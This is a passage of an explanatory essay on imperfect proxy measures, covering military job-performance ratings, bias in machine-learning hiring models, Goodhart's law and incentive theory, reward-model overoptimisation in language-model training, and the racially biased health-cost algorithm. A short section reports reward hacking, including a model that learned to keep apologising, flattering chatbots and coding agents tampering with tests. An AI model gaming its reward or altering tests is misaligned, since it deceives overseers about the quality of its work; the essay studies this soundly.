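| Job-specific ratings | 9 in the Army | 0.18 to 0.28 |

The interviews may have done well partly because the Air Force combined them with the hands-on tasks in one test. The interviews also let the Air Force cover tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to perform. Ratings in the Navy and Air Force varied more than in the Army. Supervisors' ratings correlated between 0.15 and 0.37 with the hands-on scores, and peers' ratings between 0.09 and 0.45.

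Written job-knowledge tests cost much less than hands-on tests and agree with them fairly well. For one group of Navy machinists, the correlation was 0.43, which the Council estimates would be about 0.55 without random error. However, a person who knows how to do a task may still do it badly.

The written tests have another problem when the military uses them to check the ASVAB. The ASVAB is also a written test, so someone who reads quickly or is good at multiple-choice questions will tend to do well on both. This is contamination related to the predictor, which distorts a validation study more than any other kind, according to the algebra in the first section. In all 13 Army and Marine jobs that the Council compared, the ASVAB predicted job knowledge better than hands-on performance. For Marine riflemen, verbal ability was the best predictor of written test scores by a very small margin,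 while technical ability was the best predictor of hands-on scores. A service that relied on the written test might therefore give too much weight to reading when choosing riflemen.

Ratings look much worse in the table. Even the highest Army correlation, 0.28, means that ratings and hands-on scores shared only about 8 per cent of their variation. The Council concluded that ratings were not the best available substitute for the benchmark, but it also cited Army research suggesting that ratings captured things the benchmark missed.

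The Army had gathered about 270 variables on each soldier and combined them into five broad aspects of performance. It scored two of these, technical skill and general soldiering skill, with hands-on and written tests. It scored the other three (effort and leadership, personal discipline, and physical fitness and military bearing) mainly from ratings, with some administrative records. Mental tests best predicted the two skill scores, and questionnaires about temperament and interests added little. The questionnaires improved predictions of the other three aspects, and in some cases were the best predictors.

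If the ratings had been only a noisy version of the hands-on scores, mental tests should have been the best predictors of both. They weren't, which suggests that the ratings reflected how soldiers behaved as well as what they knew how to do. It could also mean that certain temperaments make a good impression on supervisors. The administrative records reduce this worry only partly, because most of the information came from ratings.

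### Why low agreement does not identify the worse measure

Suppose that good soldiering consists of skill and effort in equal parts, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that a hands-on test measures skill perfectly and a supervisor's rating measures effort perfectly. The test and the rating then have zero correlation with each other, but each correlates 0.71 with good soldiering, and their sum measures it exactly. An army that used the hands-on test as the benchmark would discard the rating and lose its only measure of effort.

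A low correlation can also arise because one measure really is bad. If A and B are two measures that have nothing in common except the true target T, then

r(A, B) = r(A, T) × r(B, T)

A correlation of 0.28 between hands-on scores and ratings could mean that the hands-on scores correlate 0.70 with true performance and the ratings 0.40, or equally the reverse. The correlation doesn't show which measure is closer to true performance, even if one of them is called a benchmark.

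Low agreement does show that the two measures can't both be excellent. If they correlate 0.28 with each other, they can't both correlate above 0.80 with any single true target. A researcher needs other evidence to find out whether one or both fall short, and which one if only one does. The Army's questionnaires provided such evidence by showing that ratings and hands-on scores had different predictors. An analysis of the job can also show which important tasks a measure omits.

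This evidence does not settle all of the disagreement, because people may want different things from the same job. Gottfredson concludes that choosing a measure is ultimately a judgment about how much an organisation values different types of performance. An army that cares only about technical skill should prefer the hands-on test, but one that also wants reliable sergeants has good reason to keep the ratings, despite their faults.

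### Typical and maximum performance

Hands-on tests also measure people under different conditions than ratings do. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli compared two measures of supermarket cashiers' speed. The shops' electronic checkouts recorded the cashiers' ordinary speed over several weeks. The researchers also asked the cashiers to process a standard set of groceries as well as they could. Both measures were reliable, but they correlated only weakly, so many of the fastest cashiers on the test were not the fastest on an ordinary day.

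The researchers called the first *typical performance* and the second *maximum performance*. People show their maximum when they know they are being evaluated, when they accept an instruction to do their best, and when the task is short enough to keep up the effort. These conditions are mostly absent on an ordinary working day, so motivation affects the result more. Two cashiers with the same ability can have quite different daily averages if one works hard only when watched.

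A hands-on military test comes close to measuring maximum performance, since a soldier knows an examiner is watching and can make a special effort for an hour or two. A supervisor has usually seen months of ordinary work. The two measures would therefore rank some soldiers differently even if both were free of error. Which matters more depends on the job. An employer choosing someone to handle rare emergencies may care most about what that person can do at full effort, but the support company needs to know how Ben treats customers on an ordinary day when nobody is listening.

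The distinction is also separate from the usual one between objective and subjective measures. Checkout records and hands-on tests both look objective, but they measure different kinds of performance. A count of closed tickets covers months of everyday work, so in this respect it is more like a supervisor's rating than a hands-on test.

### Hiring models trained on ratings

Employers now use machine learning to screen job applications and score recorded interviews. Some models learn to reproduce the scores that human assessors gave earlier applicants. Others learn to predict how well a person will do after being hired, often with a supervisor's rating as the label. In *Machine learning applications to personnel selection*, Campion and Campion (2023) advise developers to concentrate on predicting job performance rather than simply replicating human ratings. But a model that predicts a supervisor's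 rating as the measure of job performance is still predicting a human judgment.

Such models appear to work about as well as older methods. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies and finds that models agree with human assessors about as well as the assessors agree with each other. The models' correlations with job performance are similar to those of mental ability tests, at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. The models are also much cheaper than human assessors when an employer has thousands of written or spoken answers to score.

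A finished model applies the same procedure to every applicant, unaffected by fatigue or personal dislike, but that procedure can be biased, contrary to Campion's further claim that machine learning is "incapable of subjectivity and bias". Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* that models trained on human ratings can absorb two kinds of bias. General biases, such as halo, affect everyone the raters assess, while group-specific biases depend on characteristics such as race, gender, attractiveness or accent.

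The algebra from the first section shows how this happens. A rating W consists of a relevant part R, contamination C and random error E. A model that predicts W as accurately as possible from an applicant's information x will learn the average rating of people with that information:

average of W given x = average of R given x + average of C given x

The random error averages out over many examples, so a model can be more consistent than the supervisors who supplied its labels. Contamination averages out only if it is unrelated to everything in x.

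Suppose the support company's lenient supervisor runs the evening shift. A model trained on the company's ratings will give higher scores to people who can work evenings, even if they are no better at solving problems. Assigning agents to supervisors at random would prevent this, as it would with the ticket queues. But it wouldn't help if all the supervisors marked down people with a certain accent, because a model that scores recorded interviews could learn to do the same.

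Testing the model on new ratings from the same supervisors won't reveal the problem, because the new ratings have the same contamination. A model that has learned to favour evening workers will look more accurate because of it. Campion and Campion mention several models that correlated with human ratings more highly than the human raters correlated with each other. This is possible because a second rater adds errors of their own, while a consistent model does not. If two raters correlate 0.52, a model that has captured exactly what they share could correlate up to 0.72 with either of them, but what they share may include a prejudice.

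It is sometimes unclear whether a feature is contamination. Human assessors often give longer answers higher scores, and a model trained on those scores can learn to reward length. Campion and Campion suspect that length often reflects substance, since skilled candidates have more to describe. They want developers to disclose the effect of length, and suggest limiting answer length if an employer considers length irrelevant.

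Biased labels can also affect how many people from each group get hired. American employers have to watch for *adverse impact*, which means hiring people from different groups at substantially different rates. One common test is whether a group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. According to Hickman and colleagues, the adverse impact of a model's predictions rises with the difference between the groups' average labels. If supervisors underrate one group, a model trained on their ratings will therefore tend to recommend fewer of its members.

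Changing the training data seems to help only a little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly*, gave more weight in training to minority candidates with high scores. This slightly reduced adverse impact but also made the model less accurate, as measured by agreement with the existing scores. If those scores were biased, some of the lost agreement could be an improvement. If they were fair, the change made the model worse, and there is no way to tell which from the scores alone.

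More sophisticated algorithms don't solve the problem either. The doctoral dissertation *Comparing the Validity & Fairness of Machine Learning to Regression* found that machine learning predicted no better than ordinary regression in three studies, one of which used employees' performance ratings as the target. Even if a more powerful algorithm had predicted the ratings better, it could not have separated the part of them that reflected the work from the rest. Campion and Campion repeat the programmers' old warning of "garbage in, garbage out" and tell developers to pay as close attention to measurement as psychologists have in the past.

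SIOP's general principles for selection, as Hickman and colleagues describe them, also treat a difference in group outcomes as a reason to examine the measure more closely, but not as proof of bias, because the applicants in each group may differ in their qualifications. In 2023 SIOP also recommended that scores from AI-based hiring assessments accurately predict future job performance or another relevant outcome. An employer still has to decide how to measure that performance, and one that uses supervisors' ratings can nominally satisfy the recommendation with a model that has mainly learned whom supervisors like.

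## What happens when an imperfect target is optimised

A company that uses supervisors' ratings only to check a hiring test can tolerate ratings that are partly wrong. The same ratings may serve it badly once it promotes whoever scores highest, ties pay to the score or trains a model to raise it. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the problem in his 1975 essay "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economics of incentives, summarises Kerr's argument as "you get what you pay for". Kerr took his examples from doctors, soldiers, professors and the directors of orphanages. He blamed the problem on managers' fascination with simple numerical standards and their habit of rewarding the most visible parts of a job.

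Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The saying is too sweeping, since some measures work well as targets. The harm depends on whether the measure is noisy, leaves something out, or can go up for reasons other than good work.

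### Picking the top scorer on a noisy measure

Suppose the support company wants to promote one of 100 agents, and its measure differs from their true performance only by random error. Suppose also that the measure and true performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of r between them. An agent who scores m standard deviations above the average will then, on average, be r × m standard deviations above it in true performance. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so

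average true performance of the top scorer = r × 2.5

If r is 0.39, about the corrected correlation between supervisors' ratings and output, the company gains 1.0 standard deviation. It would gain 2.5 if it could choose by true performance. Choosing the best of only four agents by true performance would also gain it about 1.0.

The winner's score also overstates its true performance. At a correlation of 0.39, true performance accounts for only 15 per cent of the winner's lead. If the measure is true performance plus error, the winner will appear to be 6.4 standard deviations of true performance better than average but will actually be 1.0 better.

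Still, the company gains something, and gains more by choosing from a larger group. The top scorer out of 10,000 would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in true performance. Selecting on a noisy measure of this kind loses some of the possible gain but never becomes harmful.

This result depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose instead that the measure is exactly right for 999 in every 1,000 agents, but a software fault adds a huge amount to the score of each remaining agent. These amounts vary so much that the agent with the largest one gets the highest score, regardless of its performance.

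| Number of agents to choose from | Chance of at least one faulty score | Average true performance of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

A validation study of 100 agents would usually include no faulty scores, so it would find a perfect correlation between the measure and the true target. But a company that used the measure to choose the best of 10,000 agents would do about as well by choosing at random.

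Developers often penalise a language model during training for drifting too far from its starting version. They measure the drift by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two versions give every answer with the same probability and grows as they diverge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the effect of this penalty depends on how common extreme errors in the reward are. If the errors are *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are very rare, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring model become more and more useful. If they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values turn up much more often than in a bell curve, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting version, even with the penalty in place. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they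 warn that future sources of reward may not.

### Rewarding one part of a job

A measure with no random error can still do harm if it leaves out part of the job. Suppose a support agent divides a day's effort between closing tickets, a, and making sure problems stay solved, b, where a + b = 1. The value of the agent's work is √a + √b, so the first bit of effort on either task is worth more than the last. An even split gives a value of 1.41. If the company pays only for closing tickets, the agent puts all the effort there, and the value falls to 1.0.

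Before the company paid bonuses for closed tickets, the ticket count could have passed any validation study. If some agents put in more effort than others but all split it evenly, ranking them by tickets closed gives the same order as ranking them by value. Once the bonus changes how they split their effort, the ranking no longer shows who does the most lasting work.

Mild pressure does much less damage than strong pressure. At a = 0.9 the value is still 1.26, so well over half of the loss comes from shifting the last tenth of effort to closing tickets. If an agent started with too little effort on closing tickets, at a = 0.2, the value would at first rise from 1.34 to 1.41. The bonus may also make people work harder, but an agent who works only on closing tickets would need to double her total effort to bring the value back to 1.41.

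Holmstrom and Milgrom developed the economic theory of such cases in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary can be the better choice.

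One economic proof concerns a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it. If the job is worthless without some attention to the unmeasured part, the owner does best to pay a fixed price, with no bonus for finishing on time. Earlier theories had treated aversion to financial risk as the main reason to avoid bonuses, but this result holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes with it for attention.

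The argument assumes that people do some useful work that nobody pays them for. A language model similarly starts reinforcement learning with useful habits from earlier training. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage is therefore to stop reinforcement learning early, so that the model keeps those habits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, extend the argument to any number of omitted attributes. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a machine a target that includes only some of them. They prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the machine could lower it and use the freed resources to raise its score, so it would not have settled.

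How much the person loses depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. If gains in some attributes cannot make up for losses in others indefinitely, and the floor is low enough, the person can end up worse off by any amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, the best balance is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The machine ends up with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, value rises, levels off and then drops quickly.

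Rewarding what the target leaves out can help only if that part can be measured reasonably well. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), an economics paper on managers' pay, argues that stronger incentives on a badly measured part of the job would only increase gaming and misallocation.

### Raising the score without doing better work

An agent who closes tickets she hasn't solved is raising the count directly rather than just neglecting part of her job. In 1992 the retailer Sears abolished a commission scheme that tied its car mechanics' pay to repair profits, because mechanics had misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Division managers at the food company Heinz who needed higher earnings than the year before got them by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services in advance.

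Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a performance measure by two properties. *Risk* is roughly how much the measure depends on luck. *Distortion* is the mismatch between what people do to raise the measure and what they would do to create value. A simple version of the model, which Gibbons sets out, shows why the second can matter more. Let a₁ and a₂ be two kinds of effort. Apart from luck, the value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, while the measure is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The worker receives a bonus of b for each unit of the measure, and each kind of effort costs the worker half its square. The worker will then choose a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, putting more effort into whatever raises the measure faster. Taking the costs into account, the best bonus is

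b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²)

Suppose a unit of effort spent on solving problems adds 1 to both the value and the ticket count. A unit spent on premature closing adds 2 to the count but takes 0.5 from the value, because customers have to start again. With a bonus of b per ticket, the agent puts b units of effort into solving problems and 2b into premature closing. Solving problems then adds b to the value and premature closing removes 2b × 0.5 = b, so the net gain is zero and the best bonus is zero. If premature closing did half as much harm, the best bonus would be 0.1, compared with 1 if agents could raise the count only by solving problems.

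The old records need not reveal this. If nobody closed tickets early before the company introduced the bonus, the count and the true value could have been almost perfectly correlated. Two measures can also correlate because the same outside conditions affect both. A company's earnings and its share price both rise and fall with the business cycle, but a manager whose pay depends on this year's earnings has a reason to neglect the long term. Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a good measure for incentives leads people to do valuable things, whether or not it correlates highly with value. Even a noisy measure can be good if the only way to raise it is to do the job well. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, add that a firm can pay for a better-aligned measure instead of adjusting the bonus on a poor one.

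Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so it exploits distortions in the target without any intention to cheat. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model in training learned to keep apologising, which raised its reward, and the training collapsed. Chatbots that flatter their users and coding agents that tamper with software tests are more familiar examples.

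AI researchers draw a version of Baker's distinction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of reward models that give written judgments, separates a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers from the performance of a system trained against it. It credits the idea to earlier evaluations. Accuracy on fixed answers corresponds to the correlation in a validation study and, like that correlation, gives little information about answers that only training will produce.

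### Measuring the damage with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Doing this directly would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model to score higher on the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

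They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gains in gold score closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

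α mostly determines the early rise and β the later decline, and their values differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) in the first formula and loses all its gain at twice that distance. It loses all its gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

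In best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly as n increases. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain on the true target peaks at 1.0 when the reward model chooses among about 150 answers. The gain is still 0.66 at 60,000 answers and falls to zero at about 24 million.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the decline occurs because the reward model inaccurately scores answers unlike any it was trained on. Light-tailed, independent noise cannot explain a decline, as the promotion example showed. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far beyond the point where length helps. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, which is consistent with this explanation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little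 better than chance.

Surprisingly, a larger language model did not reach the peak sooner, but the experiment compared only two sizes. All the models were from the GPT-3 series and too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that could, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

Later work has found the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The study judged quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the precise form of the decline is uncertain.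 Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but by less each time. Gao and colleagues had predicted something similar. In their formula, the benefit of k rounds of retraining grows only with log k, so going from four rounds to eight helps no more than going from one to two.

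The main revision concerns how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, for which the 2022 experiments gave no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They liken the problem to picking the best of many draws from a bell curve on the basis of noisy comparisons. Beyond a K of about log M, the data contain too little information to support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making things worse. A developer should therefore let K grow only in step with log M. Extra data pays off slowly as well: 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40 per cent.

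Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1 per cent for M. But log M explained 99.0 per cent, and with noisy comparisons it sometimes fitted slightly better than √log M. The experiments are convincing evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence that they follow a square root. The experiments also only reweighted or selected from existing answers and did not train a language model.

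Gao and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of using a gold model. It shows the gap between a reward model and its judges but cannot detect the judges' own mistakes. If people prefer answers that merely look right, the gold score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### When a proxy is still worth optimising

Some jobs are simple enough for strong incentives to work. Gibbons cites a firm that switched its car windscreen installers from salaries to payment per windscreen. Output rose, partly because the installers worked harder and partly because the new scheme attracted and kept faster ones. The firm could easily monitor the work, and the job had few other parts for installers to neglect.

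Even in a more complicated job, the rewarded task may help with the others. A bonus for teaching basic skills will do more good if teaching them makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking than if the two compete for a teacher's time. When tasks do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting them between jobs, so that one person does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. Ownership also makes strong incentives safer, because a franchisee who runs down a restaurant to raise this year's sales bears the loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentives.

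Rewarding A while hoping for B can also be deliberate. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals. A bonus for one goal makes sense if people already lean toward the other, as the agent who started at a = 0.2 did. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, make a related argument for employing managers who care about hard-to-measure results, such as a company's social impact. These managers' own motivation protects the badly measured goal, so the company can offer stronger incentives for profit.

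AI developers try something similar when they penalise a model for drifting from its starting version, because that version may have good qualities that the reward doesn't measure. But in the 2022 experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the settings they used.

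Stopping early is often worthwhile, because the first part of the curve brings real improvement. But the reward model's own score doesn't show when to stop, since in these experiments it kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall. Outside such experiments there is no gold score, so a developer needs another measure of quality that is not used in training.

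## Health spending as a label for illness

A second measure of this kind exposed a fault in software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's costs for the coming year as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared its scores with medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They did not name the product, but Wyden (2024), then chairing the US Senate Finance Committee, identified the developer as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth.

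### Why cost looked reasonable

Many health systems run programmes that give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. To identify those patients directly, a hospital would have to estimate how each one would fare with and without the programme. Hospitals instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, so they only have to predict need, which is simpler.

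That assumption can fail, because a nurse's phone calls may not help some very sick patients but may keep some less ill patients out of hospital. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems with accurate predictions sometimes fail to improve anyone's outcomes. But the hospitals made a more serious mistake afterwards, when they accepted cost as the measure of need.

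The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including a patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year. Spending was a sensible label because sicker people need more care and on average receive more, insurers record what they pay, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Cost was also the industry's usual choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar tools, and by the industry's estimate such tools covered about 200 million Americans a year.

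### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Earlier research suggests that the difference in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

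To see how much this affected selection, the researchers simulated an algorithm without the gap. They replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the next two candidates were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This estimates the size of the gap, but a real algorithm would be unlikely to close it completely. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which an algorithm has to predict, and it never moved a sick white patient from below the threshold to above it.

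### Accurate predictions of spending

The algorithm was nevertheless good at predicting its label, health spending. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059, a difference of about 4 per cent. An auditor who compared predicted with actual spending would have found only this small gap, and it would have given little indication of how much sicker the Black patients were.

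Care for the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Across all patients, however, care for Black patients cost more, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540, because they had an average of 1.9 active illnesses and white patients had 1.2. The lower spending on Black patients appears only when a researcher compares people in similar health, which requires a measure of health other than spending.

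Insured patients may still have no easy way to reach a clinic, or may be unable to leave a job or a child for the afternoon. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in the health system and that doctors perceive them differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The hospital spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients and more on emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with these obstacles and suggests that some of their care came late.

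Leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the problem, because past spending already reflects how easily a patient gets care. Greater accuracy would not have helped either. Mullainathan (2021), who co-wrote the study, said in a lecture that an accurate prediction of how much care people use is a biased prediction of their health. He attributed the choice of label to a habit of treating health and the use of care as the same thing.

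### Unmet need as deficiency or contamination

Suppose two patients each need care that costs $10,000. One gets $9,000 worth and the other, who has trouble reaching a clinic, gets $7,000 worth. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the second patient lower.

The label seems deficient because it leaves out need that nobody treats. It also seems contaminated, because spending depends on access to care as well as on illness. The algebra from the first section shows that these are two descriptions of the same gap. Let N be the cost of the care a patient needs and a the fraction she receives. The true target is T = N and the working target is W = aN. Ignoring random error, T = R + D and W = R + C, and there are two natural ways to fill in the parts:

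| Description | Relevant part R | Deficiency D | Contamination C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label misses untreated need | aN | (1 − a)N | 0 |
| Poor access pulls the label down | N | 0 | −(1 − a)N |

Either way, W − T = C − D = −(1 − a)N, which is −$3,000 for the second patient. The error in a validation study also depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it is the same under both descriptions.

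The wording can still affect what a developer does. A developer who thinks of the label as deficient will look for a measure that includes untreated illness, while one who thinks of it as contaminated may try to adjust spending for access. Some errors, such as those from an overpriced hospital or an unnecessary scan, are only contamination, because they raise spending without any corresponding need.

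### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic illnesses would flare up during the year. The researchers trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. This is what they found among the 3 per cent of patients that each model scored highest:

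| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured, but all three did reasonably well on all three outcomes, and their predictions were highly correlated. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A hospital that looked only at the cost and illness columns might have missed this and thought the choice of label mattered little. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this kind of difference to *label choice bias*, the error from training on a recorded label instead of the outcome that matters.

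A hospital that cares only about money should prefer to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost. The most obvious defence of using total cost is that a programme meant to save money should select expensive patients, but Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. The programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. In the table, even the illness model found nearly as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model did.

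Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but they seem to have done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

### Objections and later changes

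A count of chronic illnesses is also only a working target. It gives mild and dangerous conditions the same weight, but this matters less because the blood tests and blood pressure readings, which measured severity, showed a gap in the same direction. The count also misses undiagnosed illnesses, which are more common among people with poor access to care, so the study probably understated the gap.

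*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) stresses that the finding came from one algorithm at one medical centre. But the algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured people, and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The finding therefore extends beyond one medical centre, but the repeat analysis tested the same algorithm. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) address other algorithms in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, where they report that they worked with dozens of insurers, hospitals and other organisations and found biased algorithms in use throughout the health system.

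The maker also tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and left the rest of its system unchanged. The excess fell by 84 per cent, from 48,772 illnesses to 7,758. The maker and the researchers then began working together on a better label for a future version. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the study, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

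Later work partly supports the change of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared Black and white patients using a statistic based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the two groups differed significantly when patients were selected by cost, but not when they were selected by chronic illness. Among lower-risk patients, the groups differed significantly under either label. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) raises the broader objection that a better label estimates each person's need more accurately but does nothing about the unequal spending that distorted the cost label. That is correct, although a programme that enrols more under-treated patients does direct some care to them.

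In early 2024 the US agency that oversees Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, said that before private Medicare plans use an algorithm, they should make sure it does not perpetuate bias. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, welcomed the step but wanted the agency to clarify what proper use of an algorithm means, according to Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches*. The details matter because the cost algorithm would have passed a check that compared predicted with actual spending in each racial group.

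### Predicting A while hoping for B

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that any algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce a racial bias in the proxy and apply it on a much larger scale. Their title is adapted from Kerr's 1975 essay, which described people changing their behaviour to earn a reward. With health spending, the bias was in the records before training began, so it didn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

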